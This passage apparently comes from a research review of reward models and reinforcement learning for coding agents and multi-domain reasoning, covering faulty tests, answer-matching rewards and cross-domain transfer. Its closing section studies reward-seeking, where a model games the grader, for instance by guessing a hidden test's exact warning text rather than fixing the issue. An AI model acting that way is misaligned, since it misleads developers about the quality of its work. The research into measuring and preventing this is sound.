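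Reward models were also trained on three task collections, separately and together: SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, which use real GitHub issues, and SWE-smith, which creates tasks by breaking working code. "Best of 32" is the share of tasks solved when the reward model picks one of 32 attempts at each task.

| Source of training tasks | Flash: AUC | Flash: calibration error | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUC | Max: calibration error | Max: best of 32 |
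|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.076 | 61.2% | 0.774 | 0.048 | 71.8% |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.033 | 58.4% | 0.736 | 0.039 | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.087 | 58.8% | 0.742 | 0.044 | 71.4% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 | 0.034 | 60.2% | 0.772 | 0.035 | 72.0% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 0.087 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 0.039 | 71.2% |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 | 0.138 | 59.6% | 0.765 | 0.107 | 71.4% |
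| All three | 0.807 | 0.067 | 61.2% | 0.766 | 0.033 | 71.8% |

The reward model trained only on SWE-rebench, the best single source, did as well at selection for both agents as the one trained on the three-source mixture, and it had a slightly higher AUC. The model trained on the mixture was somewhat better calibrated.

The result for SWE-Gym and SWE-smith is more favourable to variety. Training on both datasets raised AUC by about 0.03 over training on the better one alone, for both agents, and also improved selection. But Shum and colleagues don't report the size of each training set, so the combination may have done better because it provided more data.

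The SWE-rebench result suggests that, for fixing ordinary Python issues, the choice of source matters at least as much as the number of sources. It doesn't show that a reward model can do without variety, because a model trained on SWE-rebench alone still sees issues from many repositories. The test may also favour SWE-rebench, because Shum and colleagues measured selection on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real Python issues like those in SWE-rebench. SWE-smith's artificial bugs resemble those issues less. A test on other languages or other kinds of work might favour the mixture.

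A later reward model did much worse on one of its training sources than on the others. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a model that explains its verdict before answering YES or NO. They trained it on attempts by one Qwen model at tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith, and tested it on other issues from the same collections. Its accuracy was 78% overall, with 82% on SWE-smith, 78% on SWE-rebench and 62% on R2E-Gym. About two thirds of the test attempts were successes, so a model that always answered YES would have scored 66% overall and 68% on R2E-Gym, where it would have beaten the trained model. Hu and Chong suggest that the model had too little training data from R2E-Gym.

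### Adding the score to the tests

The final SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 records from roughly 170 repositories. Using it to choose among Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempted solutions raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. This gain may be slightly inflated because Shum and colleagues also used the benchmark to choose their training recipe.

The reward for reinforcement learning combines the test result with SWE-RM's score, s. An attempt earns 1 + s if it passes the tests, s if it fails, and s − 0.5 if the agent never finishes. A passing attempt therefore never earns less than a failing one, and the score ranks attempts within each of those two groups. The score can't lift a correct patch that fails the tests above a wrong patch that passes.

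A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt after training with the combined reward, and 51.8% after training with the tests alone. Training on SWE-RM's score alone brought faster progress at first but a weaker final result. Shum and colleagues also tried a poorly calibrated reward model, trained on only 5,000 records, whose best-of-N performance they describe as comparable. The table shows the results on other benchmarks, two of which cover several programming languages. Terminal Bench tests work at the command line.

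| Benchmark | Tests and SWE-RM | SWE-RM alone | Tests alone | Poorly calibrated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Live (Lite) | 22.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7% | 33.0% | 33.3% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0% | 18.8% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5% | 31.3% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward scored highest every time, 1.5 to 2.5 points above the tests alone, so the benefit isn't limited to the benchmark on which Shum and colleagues tuned SWE-RM. But the gains are small. The three points on Verified amount to 15 tasks, and because all the benchmarks test the same few trained agents, one lucky training run could raise the scores on every benchmark. The damage from the bad reward model is much clearer. SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests, which is encouraging for tasks that have no tests.

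### Training on faulty tests

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* measured how faulty tests affect reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every condition in SWE-Gym's fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged a condition as possibly too strict, each wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it judged it reasonable.

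Tests that reject correct fixes were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small Qwen model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

The faulty tasks that harm training are those the model sometimes solves. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, which seems to remove many of the faults, but reinforcement learning already ignores a task if every attempt at it fails. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the agent could learn. In one such task, the agent must make pandas warn users about an outdated way of passing data. The task description doesn't include the text of the warning, but the test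 passes only if the warning matches pandas's original sentence word for word. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. The reward therefore favoured guessing or remembering the sentence over fixing the issue.

The researchers then trained the small model on sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. The table gives average resolve rates on the 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they had not used to choose when to stop training.

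| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original SWE-Gym tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Auditing the tasks added 2.4 and 2.7 points, while replacing the never-solved tasks brought no overall gain. The gains from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than any run on the original tasks.

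The extra tests in the last row are meant to catch wrong patches that pass the existing tests. On the audited tasks, at least 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong. The extra tests caught only about a quarter of these and made no detectable difference to the results. Some wrong patches also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so an improvement might not show up in the results.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a cheaper filter. An AI judge explores each task's repository and checks whether the instruction is clear and the tests match it. Training on the tasks that passed improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

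Faulty tests affect reward models differently from reinforcement learning, because a reward model learns from every label. If a task's tests reject all correct fixes, the task has no effect on reinforcement learning, but a reward model learns from it to answer NO to good patches. Shum and colleagues dropped tasks with no successful attempt, which makes more sense for training a reward model than for reinforcement learning. But this leaves in the faulty tasks that agents sometimes solve, as well as the wrong patches that pass. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied training set to average out the remaining noise. That is plausible for random errors but less so for systematic ones, such as tests repeatedly passing patches that break code they don't cover.

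Another approach relies less on tests. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on 24 features of how agents behave in real sessions with users, and on sparse evidence of how the work turned out. On the SWE-bench tasks where the choice of attempt could affect the result, using the model to choose among eight attempts beat choosing at random by 15.9 points.

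### Thousands of repositories in SWE-rebench V2

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) offers far more varied training material than the collections behind SWE-RM. Its 32,079 tasks, filtered from 29.5 million pull requests, cover 20 programming languages and 3,617 repositories. Python and Go each account for about a fifth of the tasks.

An AI agent tried to work out how to install each project and run its tests. It had one try per project and succeeded for only about a fifth of them. Three language models then removed tasks with unclear issues, and the pipeline ran each remaining task three times to exclude tests with inconsistent results. Another 120,000 tasks come from pull requests without a linked issue, so a language model wrote their descriptions. In a check of 509 of these descriptions, 23% gave away some detail of the solution.

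The filter for unclear issues misses some of them. On SWE-bench tasks that people had already reviewed, one model with the chosen instructions caught only about a tenth of the issues the reviewers considered underspecified, though the three models together should catch more. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore also use a language model to label each remaining task as clean or flag its main problem. The flags cover unrelated tests that may break, names that the tests require but the issue omits, essential information available only through a link, and vague requirements. They also cover unrelated changes in the gold patch, unstated specialist knowledge, and tests mixed in with the solution's code. Developers can leave out flagged tasks or keep only certain kinds.

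In samples with a similar mix of languages and patch sizes, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the flagged ones with three attempts per task, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%. This gap suggests that the flags identify real problems, but a vague issue is also harder to solve even if its tests are fair. The flags are based on a model's reading of the task and, unlike the findings of the SWE-Gym audit, were not confirmed with alternative fixes.

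Badertdinov and colleagues didn't train an agent or a reward model on the collection, so the benefit of its variety is untested. Researchers could use the collection to run a better experiment, training one reward model on tasks from a dozen repositories and another on the same number of tasks from thousands of repositories, matched for language, difficulty and flags. They could then test both models on projects and languages that neither had seen.

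## Reinforcement learning with rewards from many domains

A developer who uses reinforcement learning to train one model on law, chemistry and code needs a reward for each domain. A single reward model that could judge all of them would be convenient. However, accurate rewards in every training domain don't guarantee that the model will improve in domains it wasn't trained on, and training with even a crude reward in one subject may bring out abilities that help in many.

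### Comparing a free answer with a reference answer

VersaPRM and SWE-RM evaluate solutions without a reference answer. When one exists, a reward model has the easier task of answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues used for grading. The model checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The reward can be its verdict, 1 or 0, or the probability it gives to "yes", so that a doubtful match gets a value between 0 and 1.

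A simple rule can compare letters or whole numbers, but rules often fail on other answers. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question whose reference answer is 4.9 J. If a model answers 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity, the rule marks it wrong. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a rule could check the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics problems examined and 45.4% of the questions from many subjects.

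Su and colleagues trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether an answer matches a reference answer. Their questions came from Chinese school mathematics and from ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions in at least 48 subjects. They removed the wrong options, so a model had to write its own answer. During training on 40,000 of the questions, a small Qwen model wrote four answers to each, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. They trained the reward model on these 160,000 judgements, so nobody had to label answers by hand.

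Su and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the small model on other questions with different rewards. On the multi-subject test, the model started at 15.0%. A rule that looks for the reference text in the answer raised this to between 24.2% and 26.3%, depending on the training algorithm, and the 7B reward model raised it to between 27.3% and 31.2%. They point out that their best result is 0.9 points above the corresponding result with the 72B judge as the reward. Averaged over all three algorithms and both ways of scoring, the two rewards are nearly equal, at 29.1% and 29.2%, which is still a good result for the 7B model because it is a tenth of the size.

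The gap between the reward model and the rule widened with more training. As the number of questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the multi-subject score climbed from 30.8% to 35.0% with the reward model and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently and could accept an answer that mentions several possibilities, so a model trained with it for a long time may mostly learn the rule's quirks. The reward model also beat the rule by about ten points on two question collections that were not in the reward model's training data.

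A weakness of the study is that Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the reward model's training data and marked the final tests. Some of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa above 0.86), but the agreement could drop once training has pushed a model's answers towards those that one judge accepts. The scores may also be low because some exam questions are unclear without their answer options, as Chandak and colleagues found.

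Ma and colleagues trained a smaller checker, with 1.5 billion parameters, that writes a short chain of thought before its verdict. For their questions, they started from about five million instructions collected from the web, kept those with a short human-written answer, and dropped the easier mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each remaining question eight times, and they discarded the questions it always or never solved. This left about 230,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. They also trained the checker on Gemini's attempts and its verdicts on them.

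Training with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 26.3% to 42.9% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 61.8% and 41.7%, so the method roughly matches the developer's ordinary training.

### Using the model's own probabilities

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute the reward from the model's own token probabilities, without a separate checker. After the model has written its reasoning and an answer, they replace its answer with the reference answer and measure the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference. These probabilities should be high if the reasoning leads to the right answer. The reward is their average minus the average the model assigns to the same answer without any reasoning, so an answer that is easy to guess from the question receives little reward.

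Multiplying the token probabilities would give the likelihood of the whole reference answer, but a single improbable token can make the product very small. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the likelihood instead of the average, the trained model scored 33.5% rather than 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems.

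They also had people mark answers to 50 general and 50 mathematical questions, and measured how well each reward separated right answers from wrong ones. On the general questions, the probability reward did clearly better than a rule (AUC 0.61) and Ma and colleagues' checker (0.69). On mathematics, where answers are easier to match, the rule reached 0.95 and the checker 0.92.

The table shows how much these differences matter after training. Yu and colleagues tested all the models, which start from Qwen2.5-7B. The general benchmarks include MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

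| Reward | Training questions | Average of four general benchmarks | Average of three mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 44.9% | 35.7% |
| Rule (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Mathematics only | 52.6% | 46.8% |
| Rule | Web questions without mathematics | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| Trained checker (General-Reasoner) | Web questions | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| Likelihood of the reference (VeriFree) | General reasoning questions | 52.6% | 45.0% |
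| Average probability (RLPR) | Web questions without mathematics | 56.1% | 50.3% |

Training on the same questions with the probability reward instead of the rule added 1.4 points on the general benchmarks and 0.6 in mathematics. These gains are smaller than one might expect from the AUC figures. A noisy reward can still move a model in roughly the right direction, as long as it is right more often than wrong.

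The ranking of methods also depends on who runs the test. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which introduced VeriFree, reports that VeriFree matches or beats training with a checker. It ranked lower in Yu and colleagues' tests, although they used its official code. Each team had more reason to tune its own method than its rival's.

All of these methods assume that a correct answer resembles the reference. But a conversation has no reference answer, and a bug can have many correct fixes. Two ways to avoid this assumption are rubric grading and a reward model trained on people's preferences, which scores the whole response without a reference.

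### Adapting to different preferences

A reward model of the second kind may have to judge the same answer differently for different users. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in how formal, detailed, technical, objective and well organised they were, and then wrote a request to suit each answer. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

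The best reward model, Qwen3-235B, picked the fitting answer out of four 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It is a general language model prompted to rank the answers. Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters, came within 0.2 points of it and was much more consistent. When Zhou and Li reworded each request in two other ways, Skywork ranked all four answers in the same order every time for 58% of the requests, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

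The four answers to a mathematics or coding task are all correct, so a low score there shows that a reward model often fails to identify the kind of answer the user asked for, not that it misjudges correctness. Some of the requests may also be ambiguous, since language models wrote them and Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the tasks by hand. Testing people on the same choices would show how much of the shortfall comes from the reward models rather than from ambiguous requests.

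None of these researchers' reward models covers both knowledge questions and software engineering. Su and colleagues used exam questions, Ma and colleagues used short-answer questions from the web, and SWE-RM learned from the records of coding agents. Their work therefore doesn't show whether one reward model could judge exam answers and repository patches equally well. Researchers could test this by training three reward models on equal amounts of data, one on exam solutions, one on patches and one on an equal mix of the two, then comparing all three on both tasks.

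### Training on software changes alone

Even if every domain needs its own reward, training in one domain might improve a model in others. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on GitHub issues alone. They collected 11 million pull requests, excluding those from SWE-bench's repositories, and selected bug fixes with a linked issue. The model received the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and had to write a patch.

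The reward was the similarity between the text of the model's patch and the gold patch, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model's patch had the wrong format. This allows training on millions of changes without running tests. But a correct fix that looks different from the gold patch gets a low reward, so training does little to encourage other solutions. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that required an exact match, but that reward stayed near zero throughout training.

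The trained model resolved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing among 500 patches for each task with the help of tests it had written. The table compares its scores on other benchmarks with those of a version trained to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) instead of by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Original Llama | Reinforcement learning on issues | Supervised fine-tuning |
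|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| MMLU | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.3% |
| HumanEval+ (writing functions) | 76.2% | 79.9% | 73.2% |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about running code) | 61.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using libraries), completion version | 29.1% | 29.1% | 24.3% |

Most of the 10.5-point gain in mathematics comes from following the required answer format. The strict marking accepts only one format, which only the model trained by reinforcement learning used consistently. When Wei and colleagues also accepted boxed answers, the usual format in mathematical training data, that model's lead over the original model shrank to 2.8 points. The 0.3-point gain on MMLU is small enough to be chance.

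Reasoning about running code, which is close to fixing bugs, showed the largest gain that a change of format doesn't obviously explain. The supervised version gained almost as much there but got worse on most of the other tests. So the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on software issues can preserve a model's general abilities, and weaker evidence that it makes the model better at mathematics or exam questions.

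### Mathematics, code and puzzles

*SWE-RL* tests transfer from one domain. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, short programming problems and logic puzzles, separately and in every combination. Most rewards were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper's text does not give the code score for all three domains together, but it can be calculated from the other averages.

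| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% | 45.1% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2% | 75.1% | 25.3% | 48.9% |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1% | 74.9% | 55.2% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% | 48.4% |
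| All three | 49.8% | About 74% | 49.7% | 56.6% |

Training on one domain can raise or lower scores in another. Puzzle training raised the mathematics average by seven points, and adding mathematics or puzzles to the code data slightly improved the code score. But adding data from other domains to the puzzle data always lowered the puzzle score. Training on mathematics and puzzles together cut the code score by 22.6 points, though neither caused a comparable drop alone. The drop disappeared when the mixture also included code.

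Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data gives stronger and more balanced performance. The combination of all three did have the best average. But if they pooled the full training sets, it also had about 40,000 problems, twice as many as the puzzle and code sets together, so the extra data may explain part of its lead.

Much of the apparent transfer and interference may again come from format. The base model scored 0.3% on ZebraLogic, one of the two puzzle tests, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.5%. Training only on code raised the base model's score to 31.2%. This training more likely taught the model to present an answer that the grader could read than to solve logic puzzles from scratch.

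In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the base model on one set of puzzles and then tested it on MBPP's short Python exercises with three different prompt templates. It scored 3.0%, 51.8% and 64.4%. Changing the template can therefore shift the code score by more than the 22.6 points lost after training on mathematics and puzzles. They tested every mixture with the template used in training, so a mismatch can't explain that loss. But the model could still have stopped writing code in the expected form while keeping the skill.

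### Changing the questions and the reward separately

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the training questions and the reward separately. Studies of transfer often change both together, which makes it hard to tell which mattered. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters the same way each time, on 5,000 questions from one of three sources: competition mathematics, Ma and colleagues' web collection, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a Skywork reward model, which was trained on human preferences and scores responses without a reference answer.

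The third column below gives the average score on seven tests in mathematics, science and code. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's chat replies over standard replies, with an adjustment for reply length.

| Questions | Reward | Mathematics, science and code | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 42.8% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 52.9% | 29.9% |
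| Web, many subjects | Answer check | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 52.2% | 34.3% |
| Web, many subjects | Preference model | 51.7% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Preference model | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Preference model | 52.9% | 61.2% |

The choice of training questions and reward made little difference to scores in mathematics, science and code. A model trained only on chat, with no answer key, did as well on average as one trained on mathematics. With the number of questions held equal, web questions from many subjects did no better than mathematics alone under either type of reward. Ma and colleagues' own 4B model, which was trained on 46 times as many web questions, averages 54.1% on the same tests, only a point or two more than these models.

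The comparison of 7B models in *RLPR* suggests the same thing. On the four general benchmarks, training on mathematics alone raised scores by 7.7 points, compared with 9.9 for General-Reasoner. But in a closer comparison, where both models were trained with rule-based rewards, training on web questions without mathematics scored higher than training on mathematics questions, by 1.9 points on TheoremQA and 4.3 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. Broader questions can therefore help, but most of the improvement seems to come with almost any training.

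The most likely reason is that short training mainly brings out abilities that the base model already has. Training on a thousand chat requests raised Yin and colleagues' model from 71.6% to 76.4% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and training on five thousand raised it only to 79.2%. The improvement came from better reasoning, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and badly formatted answers were already rare before training.

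Code may be different. An 8B base model from the same family scored 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the 4B model's 58.5%, and then reached at least 84.8% after every kind of training. Its low initial score may just reflect code presented in a form the grader didn't accept, since the larger model was probably not worse at writing code.

Conversation scores depended much more on the type of training. Models trained with answer checks scored 35% or less on AlpacaEval, and the preference model helped most when the questions were open-ended. The advantage of chat training was smaller with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, but it still scored 21.9%, compared with 8.9% for mathematics training.

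The reward model behind these gains picks the fitting answer only 46.6% of the time on *RMGAP*. A reward model can evidently improve a model's replies overall even if it is poorly sensitive to individual preferences. It might still push every reply towards a single style, which an average win rate would not show.

### When updates pull in opposite directions

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, rewarding correct final answers, and on chat, using a preference model for the reward. They found more interference than Yin and colleagues did.

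Training on one domain after the other made the models lose some of their earlier skill and limited what they learned next. When Llama trained on chat and then mathematics, its average chat score ended at −0.1 (one of the chat tests allows negative scores), compared with 31.0 in the opposite order. When Qwen trained on mathematics and then chat, it finished 9.6 points lower in chat than a version trained on chat alone. Mathematics training makes a model's outputs less varied, which may leave it fewer different replies to learn from afterwards.

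Mixing the domains in every batch didn't solve the problem. Even when mathematics made up 90% of the mixture, Qwen did worse at mathematics than when it trained on mathematics alone. Cai and colleagues traced this to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters to earn more reward. If the gradients for two domains point in partly opposite directions, a step that helps one harms the other.

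For example, in a model with only two parameters, the gradients might be (1, 0) for mathematics and (−1, 1) for chat. Their sum is (0, 1), which brings no progress in mathematics. An existing method called gradient surgery removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The gradients then become (0.5, 0.5) for mathematics and (0, 1) for chat, and their sum is (0.5, 1.5). This step makes progress in mathematics and as much progress in chat as before. Cai and colleagues apply the method separately to each component of the network, because two domains may conflict in one component and agree in another.

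| Model | Training on mathematics and chat | Mathematics | Chat | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Surgery on the whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Surgery on each component | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Surgery on the whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
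| Qwen2.5-7B | Surgery on each component | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Surgery on each component raised the overall average by 4.3 and 4.5 points over plain mixing. The existing method, surgery on the whole model, achieved nearly all of this gain, and the component version scored only 0.1 and 0.7 points higher. Its lead grew to 2.3 points when Llama also trained on following instructions. Most of the improvement from surgery was in chat, and Llama's mathematics score fell slightly with the component version. This suggests that training on mathematics had limited improvement in chat under plain mixing.

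The choice of rewards may explain why Yin and colleagues saw less conflict. When they trained on mathematics and chat with one preference model, the AlpacaEval score was 54.0%. When they checked the mathematics answers against a key instead, the AlpacaEval score fell to 46.5%, while MATH500 rose from 78.6% to 81.0%. Cai and colleagues used only the second arrangement. Some of the interference between domains may therefore come from combining two kinds of reward. Using a single reward model for all domains could reduce it, with slightly lower mathematics scores.

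### Reward-seeking as a possible cost of variety

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn reward by doing what users want or by working out what the grader rewards. A model that optimises for what it predicts the grader will reward is called a reward-seeker. The two approaches lead to the same answer on most tasks, but they differ when the grader is faulty. In the pandas task from SWE-Gym, for instance, an agent that guessed the exact warning text in the hidden test earned more reward than one that only fixed the issue.

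*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to measure this tendency. A reward-seeker should behave differently if its beliefs about the grader change, but changing those beliefs alone gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts to write them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

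The researchers therefore make the model believe that the grader wants one thing and users or developers want another, by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that present these preferences as facts. They then check which preference the model follows. They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

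The researchers measured how one model changed between earlier and later stages of a single training run. This doesn't show that variety caused the change, because comparing narrow with varied training would require separate runs.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Its theoretical prediction is that, with computing power fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

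A simple count makes the prediction plausible. If a training run's 100,000 attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward every time. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, such a trick can earn reward in only 1,000 of them, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all 100,000.

The same argument applies to careful reasoning, which also helps in almost every domain. Varied training could therefore make a model more capable, more inclined to seek reward, or both. The result would depend a lot on how often the graders reward something other than good work, and the audits of SWE-bench and SWE-Gym found many tests that do.

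A direct experiment would train two copies of a model using the same amount of compute, one in a few environments and the other in many, and then give both the test with conflicting beliefs. Repeating the experiment with repaired graders would show whether faulty graders give reward-seeking its advantage.
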